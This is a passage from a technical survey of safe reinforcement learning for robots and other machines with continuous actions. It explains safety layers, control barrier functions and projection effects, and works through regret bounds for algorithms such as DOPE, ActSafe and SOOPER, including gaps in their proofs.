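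Yun and colleagues' own method replaces the switch with a layer that moves each proposed action to the nearest permitted one. The task policy trains with this layer in place and comes to rely on it. When they removed the layer from a trained policy, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes.

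## Choosing a safe action from a continuous range

In a finite problem, an agent can check every action available in its current state, set the probabilities of the unsafe ones to zero, and scale up the others until they add up to 1. It can't check every action in a continuous range of motor commands, because there are infinitely many.

Dividing the range into bins produces a list of actions that soon becomes too long to check. With ten bins for each of seven joints, a robot arm has ten million possible actions. At a microsecond each, checking them all would take ten seconds, and a walking robot may have to choose 50 times per second. The list can also miss the safe actions. If one joint's command must lie between 0.22 and 0.28 and the nearest bins represent 0.2 and 0.3, every listed action is unsafe, although infinitely many safe ones exist.

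### Projection, replacement and restricted sampling

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to guarantee a safe action. The car in the earlier example has D = 9 m and v = 5 m/s, and must satisfy v² ≤ 3D after each tenth of a second. Its commands range from −1.5 m/s² (braking) to 2 m/s² (accelerating). Commands up to 0.49 m/s² are safe, but the policy outputs 2 m/s².

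Projection executes the nearest safe command, 0.49. Replacement executes some other safe command, such as the backup's full braking or a random value between −1.5 and 0.49. Restricted sampling, also called masking, changes the policy's sampling distribution so that the policy never proposes 2.

One way to restrict sampling is to squeeze the range from −1.5 to 2 into the range from −1.5 to 0.49. An output of 0, which normally means coasting, then becomes braking at 0.65 m/s². Another is to cut off the distribution at 0.49 and scale up the remaining density.

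*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends both ideas to several motors. Its "ray mask" pulls every action along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set until the whole range fits inside. Cutting off the distribution is harder because the remaining probability has no simple formula. The program samples actions with a random walk of N³ steps for N motors, or 343 steps for seven motors. It also treats the remaining probability as a constant when it updates the policy, so the gradient is approximate. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) develops better estimates of the probabilities.

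Masked agents earned more reward and learned faster than plain PPO on all four of Stolz and colleagues' tasks. However, the masking methods need a convex safe set, meaning that any action on the line between two safe actions is also safe. An obstacle straight ahead violates this condition, since steering left or right may be safe while the average of the two causes a collision.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. All three prevented every violation, and replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average. The comparison put masking at a disadvantage, because their version could use only the safe actions inside a box centred in the full range and had to discard the other safe actions.

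### A safety layer for one constraint

Projection usually requires a program to solve an optimization problem at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduce it to a few multiplications. They assume that the agent can measure a safety signal c, such as a temperature, which must stay at or below a limit C. A small neural network learns how strongly each part of the action changes the signal in one step:

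c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

Here g(s) is a list of sensitivities, one for each motor, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the policy proposes u, the safety layer looks for the action a that

minimizes ½‖a − u‖²  subject to  c + g · a ≤ C.

If u already satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, where c + g · a = C. The shortest way to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, which here is the direction of g, so a = u − λg for some number λ. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives c + g · u − λ(g · g) = C. The full solution is therefore

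a∗ = u − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g · u − C) / (g · g)).

For example, a tank at 70 °C has a limit of 72 °C and two heaters that raise its temperature by 3 and 4 °C per step at full power, so g = (3, 4). The policy proposes powers of 0.8 and 0.9, which would add 2.4 + 3.6 = 6 °C and overshoot the limit by 4 °C. Dividing the overshoot by g · g = 25 gives λ = 0.16. The layer subtracts λg = (0.48, 0.64), leaving powers of 0.32 and 0.26. These add 0.96 + 1.04 = 2 °C, which brings the tank to 72 °C.

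Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within walls. Across ten runs per task, the agent with the layer never violated a limit in the evaluation episodes interspersed with training. This result excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train the network for each task, which ended at a time limit or a violation. In the spaceship tasks, the agent learned to reach the target only with the layer. Penalizing the agent for coming near the walls did not prevent violations at any of the six distances they tried.

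### Corners, power limits and momentum

The formula is exact only if at most one constraint limits the action at a time. A robot touching two walls in a corner might propose moving 1 unit towards the east wall and 0.5 towards the north wall. The formula corrects only the larger violation, so the robot still drives into the north wall. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their tasks, and suggest modelling the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal where constraints overlap. A general optimization program can handle several constraints at once, but it takes longer, and there may be no action that satisfies them all.

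The formula also ignores the actuators' own limits. With a temperature limit of 71 °C and proposed heater powers of 0.4 and 1, it gives −0.10 and 0.33, but a heater cannot run at negative power. If the first power is set to 0, the second heater still adds 1.3 °C, which takes the temperature above the limit. The correct powers are 0 and 0.25.

The linear model can also be wrong. If the heaters actually add 4 and 5 °C, the supposedly safe powers of 0.32 and 0.26 bring the tank to 72.6 °C. A safety margin can absorb such errors, and Dalal and colleagues set their limits slightly inside the walls. They also found that a more accurate model did not always make a better safety layer. When they collected data by repeating one random action throughout an episode, the network fitted the data better, but the layer performed worse.

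A larger problem is that the model predicts only one step ahead. In the braking example, a tenth of a second of full braking, at 2 m/s², changes the car's position by only 1 cm. If distance is the safety signal, the layer does not intervene at 9 m and 7 m/s, even though the car can no longer stop in time. It first intervenes at 0.6 m, where it calls for braking at 20 m/s², ten times what the brakes can deliver. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that machines with inertia need some slack in the limit. For this car at 7 m/s, the slack would have to be 12.25 m.

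### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function builds the stopping distance into the safety signal. It is a function h that is zero or positive in the states the machine may occupy, and every action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as h does, and at the boundary h must not fall at all. For a slow robot that can set its velocity directly, h can be the distance to the wall. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 4.5 m/s from 9 m away and up to 0.5 m/s from 1 m away.

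For the car, h = 3D − v² works but distance alone does not, because the command cannot change the car's speed instantly. If the car accelerates at a, h changes at a rate of −v(3 + 2a). This rate is zero at a = −1.5, so braking at 1.5 m/s² always satisfies the condition. At 9 m and 5 m/s, h is 2. With α = 10, the car may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s², almost the same limit as before. With α = 1, it must brake at at least 1.3 m/s². A smaller α therefore makes the filter intervene earlier.

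Yun and colleagues point out that finding a valid h for a machine with limited motor power is difficult, while applying it is comparatively easy. A poor model of the machine can make the filter useless. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a linear model in transformed coordinates. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, h became positive within 20,000 training steps and stayed positive. On two simulated walking robots, h remained far below zero throughout training because the model's error margin was so large that the filter never enforced the speed limit.

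A filter can also keep a machine safe but stop it from doing its task. If an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, the controller pushes forward, the filter cancels the push and the robot stays where it is. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) show that, for linear systems, tuning the controller and the filter together can remove such resting points.

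### Removing the filter after training

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier filter only during training in simulation. The aim is a finished policy that is safe without the filter, since noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on a humanoid robot. When an action breaks the barrier condition, the filter corrects it with the same formula as the safety layer, but uses the known slope of h instead of a learned sensitivity. The agent also loses reward for proposing such an action, and loses more when the correction is larger.

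They first tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows success rates over 1,000 random maps.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent trained without one. The penalty seems to account for most of the improvement when the filter is off, because the difference between 92.7% for the combination and 91.9% for the penalty alone could be chance. The combination had a clearer advantage when the motion was randomly disturbed, 91.7% against 87.6%. But even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

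Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real machine without a filter or further training. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and walked around them even when its velocity command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs without seeing them. For this task, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed steps 0.3 m high, but with a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. These demonstrations show that the behaviour transfers to hardware, but they do not give a failure rate. The barrier argument also applies only to simplified models of the robot, such as a point whose velocity can be set directly.

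### Many proposals, one executed action

The filter-only result reflects a general problem with projection. In the tank example, proposed powers of (0.8, 0.9) and (0.62, 0.66) both become (0.32, 0.26), and so does every other proposal that is beyond the limit and on the line through these two. They all earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer the agent toward the proposals closer to the safe range. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

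Its effect depends on where the filter sits. If the filter is part of the environment, the value network learns from experience that all these proposals are equally good. Its slope in that direction becomes zero, and a policy that follows the slope gets no signal to move back. If the filter is part of the policy, the program differentiates through the projection itself:

∂a∗/∂u = I − ggᵀ/(g · g),

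where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by g gives zero, so any signal in the direction of g disappears exactly. Suppose 71 °C would be the best temperature. A policy that always proposes (0.8, 0.9) keeps the tank at 72 °C, and small changes to its proposal can never reveal that less heat would be better. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learning can remain stuck in this way indefinitely.

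Random exploration helps if some proposals fall inside the safe set, but projection skews the sample. If the car draws its command uniformly between −1.5 and 2 m/s², 43% of the executed commands are exactly 0.49. No ordinary probability density can describe this spike, so the program cannot use the executed action's log-probability in the policy gradient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) proves that the program can instead use the log-probability of the proposed action together with the value of the executed one. The proposed action comes from the learner's own policy, unlike the recovery actions that bias PPO.

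The usual remedy for aliasing is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses one so that its driving policy needs fewer corrections and is safer if the filter is later removed. Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties on four control tasks. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one definite action per state, several runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the policy. Suitable penalties fixed this, and the results then matched or exceeded those with the filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. However, in a navigation task where the shortest path ran close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the return of A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions at random from a learned distribution.

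### Whether a filter lowers the best achievable return

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that a suitable safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run, despite these difficulties. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

A perfect filter φ meets two conditions. In every recoverable state s, φ(s, a) must be a safe action, and if a is already safe, φ must leave it unchanged. An action is safe if the next state is certain to be recoverable. The theorem also assumes that training episodes start in recoverable states, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the filter nor the rules of the task change over time.

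Safety then follows at once, because the agent never leaves the recoverable states. The argument about performance compares two agents. One may propose anything but acts through the filter, and the other may choose only safe actions. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and can produce each safe action, so for any value function Q,

sup over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = sup over safe a of Q(s, a).

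Here "sup" means the highest value the agent can reach or approach. The best achievable value therefore satisfies the same equation for both agents, and that equation has only one solution. If a policy's return with the filter on is within ε of the best possible with the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided that the same filter stays on after training. The proof covers replacement as well as projection because it does not depend on which safe action the filter substitutes.

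This is compatible with vanishing gradients, because the theorem concerns the best policy and assumes an algorithm that finds it. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that the usual conditions for convergence, such as sufficient coverage of states and actions, must also hold with the filter in place. A TD3 agent stuck on the wrong side of the boundary has not converged to the best policy, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

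The assumption that the filter is perfect is the more demanding one. A filter that underestimates the car's brakes forbids some speeds from which the car could still stop. If the best policy needs those speeds, the filter lowers the return however long the agent trains. Requiring certain recovery also excludes many noisy systems. If gusts of any strength are possible, however unlikely, a drone may have no states from which it is certain to recover.

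Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with the *Car* robot in Safety-Gymnasium. In their *Goal* task, the robot drives to a fixed target past four fixed pillars, which is easier than Scherer's version, where the layout changes. In *Circle*, it drives quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One filter uses a learned estimate of safety. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and permits the action if the robot stops safely.

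With the simulating filter, SAC had no violations during training in any of five runs on either task. With the learned estimate, it had some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. Both filtered agents finished with returns at least as high as the unfiltered ones, and on *Circle* the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting time on crashes, since high speed near the wall is both rewarding and dangerous.

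The results show that filtering need not slow learning, but they do not test the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps of training the task policy and exclude the two million steps for which the fallback policy had already trained in the simulator. On a physical robot, achieving zero violations would depend on a simulator accurate enough to train the fallback policy and check each action.

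## Bounds on the regret accumulated while learning safely

Oh and colleagues' theorem concerns the policy a filtered agent ends up with, but doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses before finding it. A regret bound limits that loss, and the strictest ones also require every policy used during training to respect the safety constraint.

### What sublinear growth means

For a safe learner, the cumulative regret R(N) over N episodes comes with a condition attached:

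J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n.

Here J_c(πₙ) is the average cost of an episode under πₙ, the policy used in episode n, and d is the budget. Regret grows sublinearly if the average loss per episode, R(N)/N, shrinks towards zero. For example, if R(N) = 100√N, the average loss is 10 over 100 episodes and 1 over 10,000. A car that never leaves its parking place loses the same amount on average in every episode, so its regret grows linearly.

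A bound on simple regret covers only the final policy, so the policies before it can incur any loss. A bound on cumulative regret is more informative because it also covers the policies used during training. If the cumulative regret is R(N) = 100√N, a policy picked at random from the N used in training has an expected regret of 100/√N.

Authors also count violations differently. Suppose the budget is 5 and the policies in two episodes have expected costs of 8 and 2. If costs below the budget can offset costs above it, the total violation is 0. If only the excess counts, the total is 3. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out that an algorithm can alternate between exceeding the budget and staying below it and still have a total violation of zero under the first method. They require the policy in every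 episode to stay within the budget.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) proves this strict kind of bound for finite problems. The agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost d_b is known and lies below the budget. Before each episode, it estimates all transition probabilities, rewards and costs from its past visits, with an error margin for each. It then looks for the policy with the highest return under the most favourable model within those margins, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

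Optimism alone could select a policy that is safe only in the favourable model. The agent therefore raises its estimate of every cost:

pessimistic cost = average observed cost + cost margin + H · transition margin.

H, the number of steps in an episode, appears because a wrong guess about the next state could add up to 1 to the cost of every remaining step. With H = 20, an average cost of 0.1, and margins of 0.05 for the cost and 0.02 for the next state, the pessimistic cost is 0.1 + 0.05 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.55. After a hundred times as many visits, the margins are about a tenth as wide and the pessimistic cost falls to about 0.145, which gives the agent more freedom.

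Both kinds of optimism matter in practice. Bura and colleagues implemented an earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, that used the reward bonus but not the favourable model. Its cost estimates were so conservative that it kept choosing the baseline policy, and its regret grew linearly for a long time.

For S states, A actions and N episodes, the regret of DOPE is at most

Õ(H³ · S · √(A·N) / (d − d_b)),

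where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The gap d − d_b is in the denominator because a baseline close to the budget leaves little room for pessimism. With a budget of 5, a baseline that costs 4.9 makes the bound ten times as large as one that costs 4.

Yu and colleagues reduce the H³ in the regret bound to H^2.5 with the DOPE+ algorithm. The earlier proof assumes that every prediction error has its largest possible effect, while theirs uses the fact that the values of the possible next states cannot vary that much at every step of an episode. If the gap is proportional to H, their bound is within a factor of √S of a known lower bound. They also repair a step in the DOPE proof that requires the penalty never to grow as data come in, because the original penalty can grow.

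These bounds are not very informative for a training run of realistic length. In a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode, a gap of 5 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no agent can lose more than 20 per episode. Even without constants and logarithms, the DOPE bound drops below that trivial limit only after 256 million episodes, and the DOPE+ bound after 13 million. The constants make this worse, because the DOPE+ penalty contains a term of at least 10,000 · H²S² divided by the number of visits. For the first 40 billion episodes, this term alone adds more than 1 to the predicted cost of every step, so no policy could pass the cost test and the agent could only run its baseline.

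### A bound for reaching a goal while avoiding danger

An expected cost is not always the natural constraint. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, limit the probability p of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal. Their first algorithm resembles DOPE. Its regret is at most

Õ(S · √(A · T³ · N) / (p − p_b)),

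where T is an upper limit on the length of an episode and p_b is the risk of the baseline policy.

That algorithm finds each policy by solving a linear program, whose solution lies at a corner of the set of permitted policies. A small change in the estimates can move the solution to a different corner, so the policy can change abruptly from one episode to the next. The second algorithm adds an entropy term that favours spreading probability over several actions, which makes the solution change smoothly with the data. Mazumdar and colleagues prove a bound without the factor 1/(p − p_b) and conclude that it stays useful when the baseline's risk is close to the limit.

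This conclusion can't hold for every number of episodes. Suppose two actions each carry a risk of 0.499, the limit is 0.5, and the baseline takes the less rewarding one. Neither algorithm may deviate from the baseline until its predicted risk, including the safety margin, is at most 0.5. That takes many millions of visits, and the agent loses the same amount in every episode until then. This phase lasts longer the closer the baseline's risk is to the limit, so the improved bound can apply only once N is large compared with 1/(p − p_b)².

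Their experiment does not test this case, because it uses a limit of 0.5 and a baseline risk of about 0.1, so the factor that the entropy term removes is only about 2.5. The problem has five states and two actions. Over five runs, both algorithms stayed within the limit, and the one with the entropy term had lower and steadier regret. The best policy chooses randomly between the two actions in the first state, with probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54, because that mixture uses exactly the permitted risk, and an agent restricted to one fixed action per state could not match it.

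### What replaces the number of states

In a continuous space, S is infinite, so all of these bounds are infinite too. These bounds depend on S because of the assumption that each state has to be learned separately. A useful bound for real-valued states must instead depend on how much an observation of one state reveals about other states, which can be measured in several ways.

The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover the space. Scale the car's distance, speed and motor command to run from 0 to 1, and divide each range into steps of width r. This gives about (1/r)² states and 1/r actions, so the factor S√A in the DOPE bound becomes (1/r)^2.5. A finer grid has more cells to explore but loses less to rounding. If rounding costs about r per episode, the total is roughly

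(1/r)^2.5 · √N + r · N.

The best choice is r = N^(−1/7), which makes the total grow as N^(6/7), or about N^0.86. Halving the average loss then takes 128 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √N bound. For the *Car* robot, with its 24 sensor readings and two motors, the same calculation gives N^(51/52), and halving the average loss takes 4.5 million billion times as many episodes. This estimate is still optimistic because it assumes that values change gradually between neighbouring cells, which they do not at the braking limit.

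A feature dimension can be far smaller. If the driver presses the brake with strength u between 0 and 1 for a tenth of a second, the speed changes from v to v − 0.1·b·u, where b is the deceleration at full braking. There are infinitely many states, but the feature dimension is 1 because the only unknown, b, multiplies a single known quantity. A measurement of b at 3 m/s therefore applies equally at 30 m/s. With m known features, regret bounds for problems without a safety constraint typically grow as √N times a power of m. However, someone has to supply the right features, and the single feature used here is not enough if the brakes weaken as they heat up.

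The maximum information gain covers cases between these extremes. It relies on a kernel, the function that tells a Gaussian process how similar the outcomes of two state-action pairs should be. After N noisy measurements,

Γ_N = max ½ log det(I + K/σ²).

K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured points, I is the identity matrix, σ² is the noise variance, and the maximum is over all choices of N points. Γ_N is the most information that N measurements can provide about the unknown function.

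In the braking example, with a signal as strong as the noise, Γ_N is ½ ln(1 + N). It grows only from 2.3 after 100 measurements to 4.6 after 10,000, because most later measurements repeat what the agent already knows. Γ_N again depends on the number of states when measuring one state gives no information about the others. For 100 such states, it is 50 · ln(1 + N/100), or 231 after 10,000 measurements.

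For kernels used in control, Γ_N depends on smoothness and on d, the total number of state and action dimensions. (From here on, d has this meaning only in statements about Γ_N and growth rates.) With the squared exponential kernel, which describes extremely smooth functions, Γ_N grows roughly as (log N)^(d+1). With the Matérn kernel, which has an adjustable smoothness ν, it grows roughly as N^(d/(2ν+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

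### ActSafe: a good policy at the end

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses information gain to prove a guarantee for continuous states and actions. ActSafe begins with a set of policies known to respect the budget. It accepts another policy only if that policy's expected cost stays within the budget under a pessimistic estimate based on all dynamics models that still fit the data.

In the first stage, the agent ignores the reward and runs the accepted policy whose path is most uncertain. This improves the model, so more policies pass the test. After n∗ episodes the agent switches to the accepted policy with the highest reward it can count on. With high probability, every episode respects the budget and the final policy is within ε of the best one that this kind of expansion can reach. The required number of episodes satisfies

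n∗ / (Γ · β⁴) ≥ constant · T⁶ / ε²,

where β sets the width of the model's confidence intervals and T is the length of an episode. If Γ and β grow slowly, halving ε takes about four times as many episodes, and doubling T takes about 64 times as many.

The theorem bounds simple regret because the agent may collect almost no reward during the first stage. If the number of episodes N is known in advance, the theorem also implies a bound on cumulative regret. The first stage takes roughly 1/ε² episodes, and each later episode adds at most ε to the regret, measured against the best reachable policy. Setting ε = N^(−1/3) makes the total grow as N^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a √N bound.

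In tests on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole attached, ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration, while a version without pessimism did. For harder tasks with camera images, As and colleagues first let the agent collect 200,000 steps during which safety violations did not count.

### SOOPER: the assumptions and the switching rule

Wendl and colleagues object that a separate exploration stage wastes effort on a policy unrelated to the task. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues the reward from the first episode. Its theory makes four main assumptions:

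- The next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, which is independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, reward, cost and model uncertainty have known Lipschitz constants.
- Each component of f has a kernel norm of at most B, a known limit on how complicated the function can be.
- The agent has a prior policy that respects the budget under every model consistent with its initial knowledge, and whose expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

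The prior policy is a backup policy that may also be fairly good at the task. The condition on its cost is demanding because it must hold from every state, including states the prior would never visit on its own. If the condition fails, Wendl and colleagues expect SOOPER to find only the best policy that it can safely reach from the prior.

During an episode, the agent keeps a running total of its discounted costs. The learner may take action a at step t only if

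cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget again. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking a and following the prior policy from then on. It adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has incurred a cost of 2. If the second term is 2.5, the learner may act. If it is 3.2, the prior takes over for the rest of the episode.

Wendl and colleagues prove from this rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They argue that the last permitted action left enough of the budget for the prior to finish. This argument is correct for a deterministic system but has a gap when outcomes depend on chance.

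Suppose a robot earns a reward each time it crosses a wet patch, but each crossing has a 10% chance of a skid that costs 40. The prior never crosses. Ignoring discounting, the predicted cost of a crossing is 4, so a budget of 5 permits it. If the robot doesn't skid, its cost so far is still 0 and the rule permits another crossing. The expected cost of two crossings is 4 + 0.9 · 4 = 7.6, which exceeds the budget, and with more crossings it approaches 40. The proof averages the prior's cost over all states that might follow the last permitted action, but the prior takes over only in some of them, often the worst. In the others, the learner continues with its full budget.

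To close the gap, the agent could deduct from its budget the amount by which each action raises the expected cost above the prior's, whether or not the harm occurs. The first crossing would then use 4 of the 5 units, and the rule would block the second.

### Planning with an early end

The learner trains inside its model of the world, where breaking rules does no harm. When an action would trigger the switch to the prior, the simulated episode ends and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would have earned from that point. If the prior would earn 35 and another permitted route earns 60, the learner learns to avoid the switch. SAILR also ends episodes at an intervention, but it gives a fixed penalty.

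This turns a problem with a budget into an ordinary one that standard algorithms can solve. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which helps it find better policies and reduces the pessimism that makes safe policies look unsafe.

### The regret bound and its proof

Wendl and colleagues prove that

R(N) ≤ O(Γ^(7/2) · √N),

where Γ is the maximum information gain after about N log N measurements. The logarithm is there because the analysis lets later episodes run longer. With γ = 0.99, for instance, episode 1,000 lasts 687 steps.

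The proof first shows that the agent earns at least as much in reality as in the planning problem with the true dynamics, because the final reward in that problem understates what the prior earns. It then splits each episode's regret into two losses. The first occurs because the rule may call the prior even when the best policy would have been safe, and the second because the learner plans with an imperfect model. Standard arguments for optimistic learning bound the second loss.

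To bound the first loss, let δ_c be the smallest amount of budget that the best policy leaves unused at any step. The rule interrupts that policy only if the uncertainty penalty exceeds δ_c, which by Markov's inequality has probability at most the expected penalty divided by δ_c. The slack δ_c has a role similar to that of the gap d − d_b in finite problems.

That expected penalty includes actions the agent was not allowed to take, so the proof has to relate them to actions of the prior. It assumes that the prior samples its actions from a normal distribution, so it could choose any of them. The resulting constant grows as exp(D²/(2σ_a²)), where D is the largest distance between two actions and σ_a is the standard deviation of the prior's actions. For two motors with commands between −1 and 1, the constant exceeds 10^170 when σ_a = 0.1 and is in the millions when σ_a = 0.5.

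Both losses are then at most a multiple of the model uncertainty along the path the agent took. Over N episodes, these uncertainties add up to at most about √(N·Γ), because observations made where the model is uncertain reduce its later uncertainty. The multiple grows as β⁶, and β grows as √Γ, so the multiple grows as Γ³. The total loss therefore grows at most as Γ^(7/2)·√N.

The step with δ_c also has a gap, because the proof requires the best policy to leave some slack in every possible run, while the stated assumptions provide slack only on average. Suppose the route contains one wet patch. The best policy crosses it at an expected cost of 4 and drives on even if it skids. Under SOOPER's rule, the prior finishes the episode after a skid, because the skid's cost exceeds the whole budget. If the prior earns 30 less from there, the agent loses 3 per episode on average, however well it has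 learned the environment, and its regret grows linearly. The theorem is therefore more convincing for machines whose costs vary little from run to run.

### How the rates compare

The table leaves out constants and, for the Matérn kernel, logarithms.

| Setting | What measures complexity | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Finite problem, DOPE | number of states and actions | √N |
| Car on a grid, d = 3 | covering number | N^0.86 |
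| *Car* robot on a grid, d = 26 | covering number | N^0.98 |
| SOOPER, one unknown feature | information gain, about log N | √N · (log N)^3.5 |
| SOOPER, squared exponential kernel | information gain, about (log N)^(d+1) | √N · (log N)^(3.5(d+1)) |
| SOOPER, Matérn kernel | information gain, about N^(d/(2ν+d)) | N^(0.5 + 3.5d/(2ν+d)) |

Wendl and colleagues call their bound sublinear, which is true only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For a Matérn kernel, this requires a smoothness ν > 3d, which means ν > 9 for the car and ν > 78 for the robot. With the common choice of ν = 2.5, the car's bound grows as N^1.81, which is worse than the trivial limit. ActSafe's theorem requires only ν > d, so its weaker guarantee covers rougher systems.

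With the squared exponential kernel, the regret bound grows sublinearly in any dimension, but for the car, √N · (log N)^14 falls below N only after about 10^60 episodes. An agent may do far better than its bound, but the bound can't be used to predict how well it will do in a feasible number of episodes.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The practical version of SOOPER replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and estimates uncertainty from how much their predictions differ. Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators with altered physics, then continued training under the correct physics. They used five tasks, including a walking humanoid and a simulated race car, with five runs per task and 128 test episodes for each estimate of cost and reward.

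SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training in all five tasks. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of every other method that also stayed within the budget. The comparison included SAILR and two standard algorithms for constrained problems that do not guarantee staying within the budget during training. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to motor commands that range from −1 to 1. The theory does not cover these errors because they are neither Gaussian nor simply added to the next state.

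Another test shows why a prior trained on a similar task is useful. A robot had to reach a target of radius 0.15 after its prior had been trained on targets of radius 0.3. Agents that learned a new policy from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes, including one that had the trained prior as a backup. An agent that started from the trained prior and used braking as its backup stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

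On hardware, SOOPER controlled a small remote-controlled race car at 60 steps per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and SOOPER started with a prior from a simulator based on the laws of motion. Across five runs, the average reward roughly doubled and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a repeat of the experiment, SOOPER started with a prior trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car and again improved on the prior without exceeding the budget.

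The car could hit some tyres and still stay within the budget, because its cost depends on its kinetic energy when it touches a tyre. A gentle touch therefore adds much less cost than a hard impact. This measure is sensible for a toy car but would not suit a machine for which any contact is unacceptable.

Other tests support the mechanism behind the regret proof. The agent called its prior less often as training progressed. When simulated episodes no longer ended at the switch, the agent continued to incur high costs in two tasks. In the cart-pole swing-up task, regret was lowest with a moderate exploration bonus, and the exact size of the bonus mattered less as training went on.

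### Where the neural-network version departs from the theory

The safety theorem holds only if the confidence intervals contain the true dynamics at every state and action. A Gaussian process provides such intervals if the kernel and the limit B are correct. An ensemble of neural networks doesn't guarantee them, because its members can all make the same wrong prediction in a region without data. Wendl and colleagues found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in their tasks, but this doesn't establish that they would be reliable in others.

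The information gain in the regret theorem is also defined for a fixed kernel. A neural network's features change as it learns, so the theorem gives no rate for such a model. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its planning problem before each episode, whereas the practical version runs a fixed number of training updates.

The theory and the experiments also set the penalties differently. In the theory, the weight on uncertainty is proportional to β/((1 − γ)σ). With γ = 0.99, β = 2, σ = 0.1, four state dimensions and costs of at most 1, the weight is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add 5.9 to the predicted cost of a single step, and the agent would rarely leave its prior. The experiments treat this weight and the exploration bonuses as adjustable settings and vary them. A larger weight made violations less likely and a smaller one allowed higher rewards,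 so the user decides how much of the theory's caution to keep.

Finally, the real race car doesn't fit the assumed form of the dynamics. Its motor responses and position measurements are delayed, so the next state can depend on earlier commands as well as the present one. Nobody can check the assumption that the prior is safe from every state by driving the car, because that would require starting it in dangerous states too. The theorems do not cover the hardware experiment, though its results are good evidence for combining a cautious prior with early switching.

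## What cannot be guaranteed in a continuous space

SOOPER's guarantees depend on smooth dynamics, a safe prior policy and constants known in advance. Every algorithm needs assumptions of this kind, for five reasons. The first and last come from continuity. The other three also apply to finite problems, but a continuous space makes the usual remedies harder to use.

### Points nobody has tried

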